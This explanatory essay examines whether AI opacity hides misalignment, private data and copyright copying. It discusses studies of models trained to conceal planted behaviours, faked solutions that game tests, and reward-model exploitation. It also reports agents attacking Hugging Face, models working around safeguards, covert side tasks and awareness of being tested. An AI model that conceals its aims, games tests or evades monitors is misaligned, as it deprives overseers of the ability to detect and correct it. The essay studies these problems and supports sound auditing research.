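The best-known experiment of this kind is an auditing game, in which one group of researchers plants a fault in a model and another group tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The researchers first trained the language model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents.

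Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only question the model, and did not find it.

The three successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth had neither, so the result doesn't show that access to the weights was decisive. Sparse autoencoders helped the successful teams, but so did searching the training data, which contained the documents about reward models. A team with the data but not the weights might also have succeeded. In that case, the fourth team's obstacle would have been that the data was withheld, not that the network was hard to interpret. Only one team worked from queries alone, so a single bad guess about where to look could also have decided the outcome.

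In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) mention a second game, in which outside access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose. They also point out that human games are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer cannot play again, so they replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with a large collection of models.

### Fifty-six models that won't confess

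Sheshadri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, gave each of their copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering every user, were easy to notice. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety, appeared only in particular contexts.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways. One method used example replies that revealed nothing. The other also penalised confessions, and worked better. Combining the two ways of planting with the two ways of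 concealing for each of the 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model. In each audit, it chatted with the target model and had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It audited every target 16 times with each tool.

Three of the query-only tools make a model produce text in an unusual form, by continuing a plain document, writing the user's next message, or completing a reply that the auditor has begun. In the "assisted" versions, another language model writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results.

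| Auditor's equipment | Type of access | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing documents, assisted | Query-only | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, assisted | Query-only | 53.2% |
| Continuing a set opening, assisted | Query-only | 51.6% |
| Ordinary chat | Query-only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without assistance | Query-only | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | Query-only | 30.9% |
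| Pushing the activations towards honesty | Inside access | 22.3% |

The honesty tool was the worst of the five that used the model's internals. It made models admit to faults they didn't have, which wasted the auditor's time. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average. The two best of the five were an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and a tool that pushed the activations in a direction associated with confessing. Each beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours.

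Whether inside access helped at all depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

| How they planted the behaviour | How they trained the model to conceal it | Average effect of adding an inside-access tool to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples of good replies | 6.7 points better (46.9% against 40.2%) |
| Conversations | Examples of good replies | 0.9 points better (34.4% against 33.5%) |
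| Documents | Examples, with penalties for confessing | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Examples, with penalties for confessing | 3.8 points worse |

The success of the query-only tools also depended on how the model had been trained. Continuing documents with assistance succeeded in more than 80% of audits on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, which is unsurprising because such models are likely to reproduce those documents. On the hardest models (last row of the table), no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and the average success rate was 22.2%.

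Inside access helped expose some behaviours in these cases but not others. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but this came out only when a conversation turned to specific laws. On one version of this model, ordinary chat exposed the scepticism in one audit out of 16. A sparse autoencoder raised this to eight, because it showed active features for regulation and criticism of government, which the auditor then asked about. The activation oracle raised it to 14, but two of the assisted query-only tools raised it to 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the inside-access tools helped reveal this. Having the model write the user's next message worked almost every time, because the imaginary users tended to say they worked there.

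A tool can also find the right clue without helping the auditor. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder picked out a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and code. The auditor also misused query-only tools, and in two thirds of the audits where it could have a model continue a document, it never did.

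A more capable auditor might do better with the same tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect this problem to shrink as agents improve. That is plausible, because the much stronger GPT-6 Astra did well on the stroke models with queries alone, though nobody had trained those models to hide anything. A better auditor would probably also do more with the query-only tools, so it isn't clear that access to a model's internals would become more useful than queries alone.

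Auditors failed nearly four times out of five on the hardest models, whether or not they could inspect the models' internals. This is more worrying than the comparison between tools, because a model competently hiding a bad aim would presumably be at least as hard to audit as these models, which had merely been penalised for confessing.

### A mistake that nobody planted

Researchers know the right answer when they test tools on planted behaviours, but these behaviours may be unlike the faults that ordinary training produces. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted.

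In one example, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a piece of code that included this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` produces a number from 0 up to but not including 1. `randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies that number by 10, rounds down to get a whole number from 0 to 9, and then adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma said it was between 2 and 9, and made essentially the same mistake in 26 of 30 attempts.

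To find out why, an AI investigator varied the prompt. When it renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 attempts. The names `upper` and `lower` also triggered the mistake, but `multiplier` and `offset` did not. Gemma apparently relied on what the names suggested instead of following the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of investigation and ran it on thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. Each investigation cost about one or two dollars. Some of the behaviours matter more for safety than an error about random numbers. In one case, a model helped an employee get around a safety review, and the automated investigator traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

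They then used the results to test the tools. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, such as renaming the two parameters, and asked whether the change would make the behaviour much more or less common. Claude had only the conversation in some runs, while in others it could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words.

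None of the tools helped. Karvonen and colleagues measured how often the predictor gave a higher probability to a change that mattered than to one that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 1,294 questions about Gemma, the tools changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the settings, and chance could explain every difference. Predictors from OpenAI and Google did no better with the tools. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 try overnight to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

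The tools sometimes improved the predictor's answers and sometimes made them worse. Their reports usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. For changes that did affect the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's reports included a statement that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. Anyone reading the conversation can already see that it contains a parameter called `max` and a claim about a range, but they still need to know whether the first led to the second.

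### Why planted faults may be easier to see

The same kinds of tools had helped in auditing games, and Karvonen and colleagues have a good explanation for the difference. Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave traces in its activations that don't fit the context, and an auditor only has to look for those. If researchers train a model to keep a word secret, for example, the word may be active just before the model replies, although it appears nowhere in the conversation. In the `randomNum` case nothing was out of place, because the cause was in the prompt along with hundreds of other words, and it was hard to tell which ones mattered.

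A dangerous hidden aim might resemble either case. Because it would come from training rather than the prompt, it could stand out as a planted behaviour does. But if it developed gradually over months of varied training, it might be spread thinly across the network. Sheshadri and colleagues give this as a reason their own models may be easier to audit than naturally misaligned ones. A tool's success in an auditing game and its failure on Gemma's mistakes are therefore both weak evidence about whether it would find a real hidden aim.

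Karvonen and colleagues' experiment was also limited to behaviour whose cause an investigator could find by editing the prompt, whereas people most want interpretability when no such edit is possible. They let the predictor read activations but not alter them, because altering them would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. None of the three tools examines the weights or traces a circuit, so another kind of tool might find the missing connections.

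Supporters of these tools often say they are mainly useful for suggesting explanations that people can then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had done this. In one, a model had answered an English question in Russian because its training data included prompts translated into English with their replies left untranslated. The researchers described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for possible explanations. In every case, the models' first three guesses included the right explanation at least 60% of the time. The tools may still have kept someone from overlooking the answer, but in these cases they found nothing that a well-informed guesser would miss.

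Another possibility is to ask the model itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, which made them much more accurate, even on kinds of prompt that the training had not covered. But they were only as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which was given only the conversation. In a further test with two small models, each could predict the other's behaviour as well as its own after the same training. The models had learned how they tend to behave, but showed no sign of being able to observe their own workings.

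These two studies deserve some extra weight. Anthropic has invested more in interpretability than almost any other company, so researchers connected with it had little reason to publish disappointing results about its tools.

### Explaining misbehaviour after it appears

Interpretability has had more success in explaining misalignment that people had already noticed. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that after GPT-4o was trained to write insecure code without telling users it was insecure, it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This is called emergent misalignment because the training data contained only insecure code and no examples of the other bad behaviour.

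In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated the reason. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after the harmful training, and found several features corresponding to misaligned characters, or personas. Adjusting the most influential feature, which they called the toxic persona, could make the misalignment stronger or weaker. The feature also helped to predict whether a given model would be misaligned. This suggests that the training had strengthened a general tendency to respond like a malicious character, which then affected answers on every subject.

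This is stronger evidence for the value of inside access than most auditing games provide, because nobody had chosen the broader misbehaviour in advance or trained the model to show it. However, researchers discovered the problem by asking the model questions. They also found that training it on a few hundred harmless examples, which requires no knowledge of personas, restored its good behaviour. The features added an explanation and a possible warning sign for other models.

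A model's written reasoning can sometimes explain its behavior with less work. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the independent evaluator METR studied what the agents had written while they worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

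Such reasoning isn't always a reliable guide, as Mythos 5's invalid arguments about simulated people show. It may also become less useful, since AISI reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### What developers find inside their own models

Anthropic already uses interpretability to check its models before release. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analyses of its internals indicated it was aware that they were transgressive. This is useful because the remedy for a model that misunderstands a rule may not work for one that represents the rule and breaks it anyway. But the actions themselves were visible without special tools.

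Awareness of being tested is a better example of something that may not show in outputs, because models don't always mention it. As cheema describes, Anthropic measured it in Mythos 5.2 by having an AI investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts from an automated audit. A second model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected awareness of a test to a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

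The rise is worrying, but its effect on safety is unclear. cheema complains that the system card hardly estimates whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. A model that notices a test might merely ask fewer questions, or it might abandon a harmful plan. Evaluators could investigate by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Yalvaçer writes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic did this with an earlier Mythos model. Only someone with access to the model's internals can run that experiment, so here opacity does keep other evaluators from getting an answer they need.

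The readings may also be wrong. Karvonen and colleagues note that system cards tend to use interpretability on questions where nobody knows the right answer, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic usually adds warnings about how far to trust the results. These warnings are justified, because the tools couldn't explain Gemma's mistake about random numbers even though the right answer was known.

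Secrecy adds to the problem of inscrutability because it usually prevents outsiders from repeating these checks. As Orgad and colleagues observe, most interpretability methods require a model's weights, but the most powerful models are often proprietary. A company could let independent auditors inspect the weights without publishing them. Until it does, the public has to rely on the company's account of its own findings.

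### Can an unreliable detector still be useful?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues in the 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that current approaches are unlikely to provide a highly reliable way to tell whether a very advanced system is deceptive, and that the field should stop promising certainty. Tools such as sparse autoencoders capture a model's activations only approximately, and what they leave out could matter. Showing that a model contains no deception is also much harder than finding an example of it, because researchers cannot know what they have missed.

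Nanda doesn't think testing from the outside is reliable either, since an advanced system could behave well for strategic reasons. He concludes that developers should use interpretability as one layer of protection among several. A probe that misses some deception could still catch cases that tests miss and help explain suspicious behaviour.

This seems the right response to the experiments, but an extra layer adds little if it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose a developer has three checks, each of which misses one misaligned model in five. If their failures are unrelated, only one misaligned model in 125 will pass all three. But if one in ten can recognise every kind of test and therefore passes every check, about one in ten will get through, however good the checks are at catching the rest. Interpretability is most valuable as a layer if it still works on models that recognise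 tests. Nobody has shown that it does, but it has a better chance than another set of questions because reading a model's activations doesn't depend on the model choosing to misbehave.

Developers already combine several kinds of evidence to argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concludes that the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this conclusion on the record of earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause misalignment, the details of how the company trained these models, and the results of its alignment assessment. Each of these alone shows only that such misalignment is unlikely or somewhat unlikely. The report lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes, which could weaken both the assessment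 and the record of earlier models at once.

A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". The company said this reflected its greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, so the change came from observed behavior rather than from examining the models' activations.

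According to the same system card, ordinary monitoring of Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5.1 caught the model working around safeguards to finish users' tasks. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the completions monitored. The monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. But the model was among the most capable Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes the failure to find deception less reassuring.

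### Detection, repair and assurance

The evidence partly supports the claim that opacity conceals misalignment. Access to models' internals has exposed some planted behaviours that ordinary conversation missed, and it provides the only direct evidence of suspicions that don't appear in a model's output. But in AuditBench, the best query-only tools found more of the planted behaviours than tools that used the internals, and three tools for reading activations made no difference to predictions about naturally occurring behaviours. The three successful teams in the 2025 auditing game had the training data as well as the weights. In the real incidents at OpenAI and AISI, the models' actions exposed the problem.

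The claim that opacity blocks the repair of misaligned models also has some support, but it is weaker. OpenAI's researchers were able to reduce emergent misalignment by adjusting the persona features. Orgad and colleagues cite a method that has removed backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger) by disturbing a model's internal representations during training. In both cases, researchers were repairing damage that they or others had caused deliberately. Emergent misalignment could also be repaired without looking inside the model, by retraining it on a few hundred good examples. Retraining would be less satisfactory for a model that can detect tests, because it might teach the model to behave well only when it detects one. Examining the model's internals could then show whether its aim had changed or only its behaviour, but no experiment has yet demonstrated this on a misaligned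 model that nobody set out to create.

The argument from test recognition is strongest when applied to assurance, where the experiments are also least helpful. AISI states that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. Opacity is part of the reason, because developers who cannot read a model's aims from its weights have to infer them from tests. But the claim that interpretability could provide this assurance is speculative. It would require a method that could show that a bad aim is absent, and current methods often fail to find one that researchers know is there.

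## Whether opacity makes privacy harder to protect

A language model can reveal someone's phone number even if it has no harmful aim. Its training data includes enormous amounts of web text containing details about real people, and some of those details stay in the weights. Nobody can inspect the weights to find out what they contain about a particular person. But the leaks begin with the data and the training procedure, and researchers have found many of them just by prompting models.

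### Why models memorise some texts

Each step of training slightly raises the probability that a model gives to the next word of some text. Spelling, grammar and common knowledge narrow down the options for most words. No general rule predicts a particular phone number, so a model can reliably get it right only by storing it.

Repeated text is most at risk, because every copy pushes the weights in the same direction. In 2022 Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that language models produced a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. The amount of other text also affects memorisation. Experiments with Hubble, a set of models released in 2025 for studying memorisation, showed that models memorised a password better when it appeared once in a small collection of text than when it appeared once in a large one.

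Models also store some text because it is unusual. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in 2019 that a learning algorithm may have to memorise rare examples to do well. If a kind of case appears only once in the training data, memorising that example may be the best way to handle similar cases accurately.

People can find leaks of training data without access to a model's weights. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, write a large amount of text and picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised. More than 600 were exact copies of training text, and some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023 some of the same researchers extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT for about $200.

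A model that writes out a phone number may have memorised it or made it up, and the output alone doesn't show which. OpenAI helped researchers studying GPT-2 check the model's passages against its training data. Researchers studying ChatGPT had to compare its passages with a huge collection of web text instead, because OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret.

### How much a model can hold

These tests show that a model has memorised something, but not how much it could memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated this capacity by training models on random text. Such text has no meaning or grammar to learn, so a model can predict a passage well only by memorising it.

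They measured memorisation in bits. Suppose a passage $x$ consists of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Writing it down takes 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in all. A model that gives the passage a probability of $p(x)$ can shorten this to $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, so the amount it has stored is

$$704 - \left(-\log_2 p(x)\right)$$

If a random string takes 704 bits to encode without the model and 300 bits using the model's probabilities, the model has memorised 404 bits of it. Anyone who can get those probabilities can do this calculation without examining the model's weights.

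Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights and found that memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Two other studies found lower figures in different settings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for models that learned random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.0 for one adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train on top of a finished model. Both figures are the most the researchers got the models to store, so the true limits could be higher.

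If the figure of 3.6 bits per weight applied to a model the size of Steerling-8B, its eight billion weights could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. That would be only about 0.02 bits for each of the 1.35 trillion tokens in its training data, so the model could not have memorised most of what it was trained on. It could still have memorised a particular person's details, because an eight-digit phone number takes only 27 bits.

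A model can learn something about its training text and still get a low reading, because the measure ignores passages that the model has only partly learned. In some of the adapter experiments, training improved the model's predictions of random text in general, but no single passage fell below 704 bits, so the reading was zero.

### A fact with no address

A bank can delete a customer's old phone number by erasing it from a database. A language model that learned the number in training has no single entry to erase. The number affected many weights, which also help the model predict other text, and nobody knows which of them to change to remove it.

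Researchers have made some progress in finding where models store facts. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues edited one layer of a model so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But in 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact with the same kind of method gave almost no indication of which layer was best to edit. Knowing where a fact seems to be may therefore not be enough to remove it.

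The surest way to delete Ana's number is to retrain the model from scratch without it, but this costs far too much to do for every request. It is much cheaper for the company to filter out any answer that contains the number, or to train the model to refuse to give it, but the number may still be in the weights.

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the information without starting again. Ideally, the result would be a model that behaves as if Ana's number had never been in its training data. Many methods train the model further to make this quantity as small as possible:

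$$L_{\text{keep}} - \lambda L_{\text{forget}}$$

Here $L_{\text{keep}}$ is the error on text the model should still handle well, and $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the error on text it should forget. Because of the minus sign, training increases $L_{\text{forget}}$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The formula depends only on the model's outputs, so a model that still stores the number but no longer produces it can score as well as one that has lost it.

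Experiments suggest that many methods for removing information from models only hide it. In 2023 Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal recovered supposedly deleted facts 38% of the time. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger restored 88% of the accuracy that models had before unlearning.

A newer approach looks more promising and does not require finding the unwanted information in the weights. In 2025 Bruce Lee and colleagues applied unlearning to a model, then trained a partly randomised copy to imitate its outputs. The copy learned little of what those outputs left out. In small experiments, this was about as robust as retraining without the unwanted data and took 60% to 80% as much computing.

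These results partly support the claim that opacity conceals private information, because facts remained in models whose outputs suggested they were gone. They also partly support the claim that opacity blocks deletion. Someone who could read the weights could check whether Ana's number was still there, but a better training method might solve the problem before anyone can read them.

### The man ChatGPT called a murderer

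A Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, and nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and the number of sons he had, according to a complaint made on his behalf by the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025). Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a standard reply.

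The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors. In March 2025 noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the false statement and fine-tune the model so that it gave accurate results about Holmen.

The weights may not have contained anything false to delete. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Meyerdierks and Jansen, 2026) points out that a hallucination is new content rather than a copy of an error in the training data. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models invent facts because their training rewards guessing. If they are right, the weights contain no record calling Holmen a murderer, and OpenAI would have to change how the model guesses.

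The model may have learned the true details about Holmen from a web page or guessed them by chance. OpenAI could investigate by searching its training data for his name, without reading any weights. noyb's statement on the case, *AI hallucinations* (2025), accuses the company of not complying with people's right to see the data it holds about them. If the accusation is true, the company's secrecy is a large part of Holmen's problem.

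OpenAI had faced a similar complaint in April 2024 about a public figure's date of birth. According to noyb, the company replied that it could not correct the data and could only block it on certain prompts. The false story about Holmen stopped appearing after OpenAI gave ChatGPT the ability to search the web. Noyb considers this inadequate because false data may remain in the system, and says Holmen can be sure the data is completely erased only if OpenAI retrains the entire model.

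But the complaint asks for fine-tuning, which would not provide that certainty. The request may still be sensible, because Holmen mainly needs ChatGPT to stop calling him a murderer, and reliable suppression could achieve that. Someone whose real address is in the weights has more reason to insist on removal, especially if the company publishes the model, because anyone can then work on it without the company's filters.

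By October 2026 the complaint had moved to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which was still handling it. Meyerdierks and Jansen also ask whether a hallucinated statement about a real person is personal data. They think the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional.

The case partly supports the claim that opacity keeps people from getting something they are owed. Holmen wants to know what information OpenAI holds about him. Nobody can fully answer that from the weights, but a search of the training data would reveal much of it.

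### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so companies have a strong interest in whether their models count as anonymous. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark have argued that models contain no personal data, because training turns the data into abstract probability weights. On this view, opacity would be a legal advantage for companies. Researchers cited in the same article reply that the storage format makes no difference. Their argument is better, because a compressed file is also unreadable until someone opens it with the right program.

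The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, took a middle position in December 2024. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. Regulators therefore have to judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in its training data:

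- someone extracts that person's data directly from the model
- someone obtains that person's data by querying the model, whether or not they mean to

Whether a model counts as anonymous depends partly on who has access to it, because regulators must consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data. A model that anyone can download may need to withstand more attacks than one that only a company's employees can use. Some models cannot be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

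The company has to provide the evidence that its model is anonymous. The opinion lists documents that regulators should look for, including results of simulated attacks and the ratio of training data to weights. The ratio matters because a model's capacity limits how much it can memorise. But resistance to known attacks does not prove that a model would resist others. If the regulator cannot confirm that the company took effective steps to make the model anonymous, it can conclude that the company has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance. Opacity then puts the company at a disadvantage, because the company cannot simply show the regulator what the weights contain.

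In July 2026 the EDPB published draft guidelines on anonymisation in general, which follow a court ruling that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that data can be presumed anonymous if nobody can single out a person's record, link it to other information or use it to infer facts that identify them. Organisations would have to repeat the assessment periodically. The consultation closed on 30 October, according to the page for the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping* (2026) list limits on memorisation among the safeguards for companies that collect training data from the web.

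Courts and regulators have so far done little to settle the question. In a case about Meta's plans to train AI on user data, a court in Cologne rejected a consumer group's argument that including sensitive data broke the GDPR. Freshfields (2025) reports that the court accepted an exemption for sensitive facts that users had made public themselves. The ruling covered what Meta could put into a model, not what remained in the weights afterwards.

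Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several GDPR violations involving ChatGPT. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes it as the only final penalty in Europe for generative AI, so the annulment left none in force.

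### Can anyone consent to unknown inferences?

Müller thinks the problem extends beyond any one model. Privacy law relies heavily on informed consent and anonymity, and Müller argues that deep opacity undermines both. To give informed consent, people need to know at least the main consequences of sharing their data, but with deep opacity not even an expert can tell them what those consequences are.

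One of Müller's examples is the intensive care of premature babies. Monitors tracked their heart rates, breathing and other vital signs, mostly to set off alarms, and hospitals discarded almost all the data. When researchers analysed such data in bulk, they found signs of potentially fatal conditions before any symptoms appeared. Nobody who agreed to the monitoring could have known the data contained this information. The discovery saved lives, but similar methods can reveal someone's political views or sexual preferences.

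Anonymity is just as hard to guarantee, because one rare fact can identify someone. Müller concludes that if a dataset provably revealed nothing about any individual in it, it would contain no information.

EU law avoids part of this problem because it does not require certainty. Under the EDPB's approach, a company has to consider the methods that people are reasonably likely to use, and check again as technology improves. This is practical, but it gives no protection against a method that appears after the data has been published, and a published model cannot be recalled from everyone who has downloaded it.

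### A guarantee that doesn't depend on reading the weights

The strongest reply to Müller is differential privacy, which he mentions as a promising technique. It limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result, whatever methods people later invent.

A simple version works for embarrassing survey questions, such as whether people have cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails answer yes or no at random. A cheat will then say yes 75% of the time and an honest person 25% of the time, so a yes doesn't prove that the person cheated. The researchers can still estimate how many people cheated overall. If 40% of people say yes, about 25 points come from random answers and the other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% of people have cheated.

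 The general definition works as follows. Let $D$ be a dataset and $D'$ the same dataset without one record. Let $M$ be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a model, and let $S$ be any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets, in either order, and every $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

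A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for cases where the main limit fails. In the coin survey, a cheat is three times as likely as an honest person to answer yes, so $e^{\varepsilon} = 3$ and $\varepsilon$ is about 1.1.

Suppose that $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta$ is small enough to ignore. Since $e^1$ is about 2.72, including Ana's record can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. If a model trained without her record had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing her phone number, a model trained with it would have a chance of at most 2.72 in 10,000. With ordinary training, the model might produce her number almost every time. The same limit means that someone who thought there was a 50% chance that her record was in the training data could become at most 73% sure after studying the model.

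Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing each training step. They calculate the effect of each example separately, shrink any effect that is too large and add random noise to the total. No single example can then change the weights by much more than the noise does. The privacy guarantee is proved from the training procedure, so it holds even if nobody can interpret the finished model's weights.

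Differential privacy answers Müller's point about anonymity better than his point about consent. It limits how much more people can learn about Ana if her data is included, but not what they can infer about her from general patterns. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise her premium because she smokes, whether or not she took part. The guarantee still gives her something definite to consent to, because she can know in advance that taking part will make little difference to what anyone learns about her, even if she can't know what they will learn.

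### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights that it had trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee has an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. This means that including a particular piece of text in the training data could make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance given by $\delta$. Google gave the model the openings of passages from the training data and found no detectable memorisation in the continuations.

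The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not each person. If Ana's address appears in ten sequences, the guarantee for all ten has an $\varepsilon$ of 20, which allows a result to become about 485 million times as likely. A limit that high gives no real protection, so developers still need to remove repeated text. The EDPB's opinion treats differential privacy as important evidence that a model is anonymous, but it does not specify how low $\varepsilon$ must be.

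Google reported that VaultGemma was only about as capable as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier. Some of this gap may be unavoidable if Feldman is right that models have to memorise rare examples to handle similar cases well.

The claim that opacity prevents assurance about privacy is therefore only partly supported. For a model trained in the ordinary way, nobody can confirm by reading the weights that they contain no personal data, and withstanding a set of attacks doesn't prove it. But VaultGemma, whose weights are no easier to read, has a proven limit on how much it can leak about each training sequence. Companies could offer the same assurance for their best models only by making them much less capable, at least with the methods Google used in 2025.

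## Whether opacity makes copyright disputes harder to settle

Models can memorise songs and novels as well as phone numbers. Copyright gives authors control over copies of their work, and Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than 100 pending lawsuits that accuse generative AI of infringing it. Many of these disputes depend on three questions of fact:

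1. Did the developer use the work in training?
2. Does the finished model contain a copy of the work?
3. Did the work shape a particular output?

Developers generally know which works they trained on, or could find out, so when an author can't learn whether their work was used, the reason is usually secrecy. Inscrutability is more likely to make it hard to determine whether a model contains a work or whether an output came from it, because nobody can look up a novel in the weights or trace a sentence back through them to its source. However, courts have decided whether a model contains a work without examining its weights.

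### Finding out what a developer used

In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had copied while developing Claude. Evidence disclosed in the case showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on books was fair use, an exception in US law that allows some copying without permission, but that fair use did not cover keeping a permanent library of pirated books. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books.

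The lawyers could compile the list of books from the pirated files without examining Claude's weights. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books. The claim that survived was about Anthropic downloading and keeping the files, regardless of what it did with them afterwards, so an interpretable model would have made no difference.

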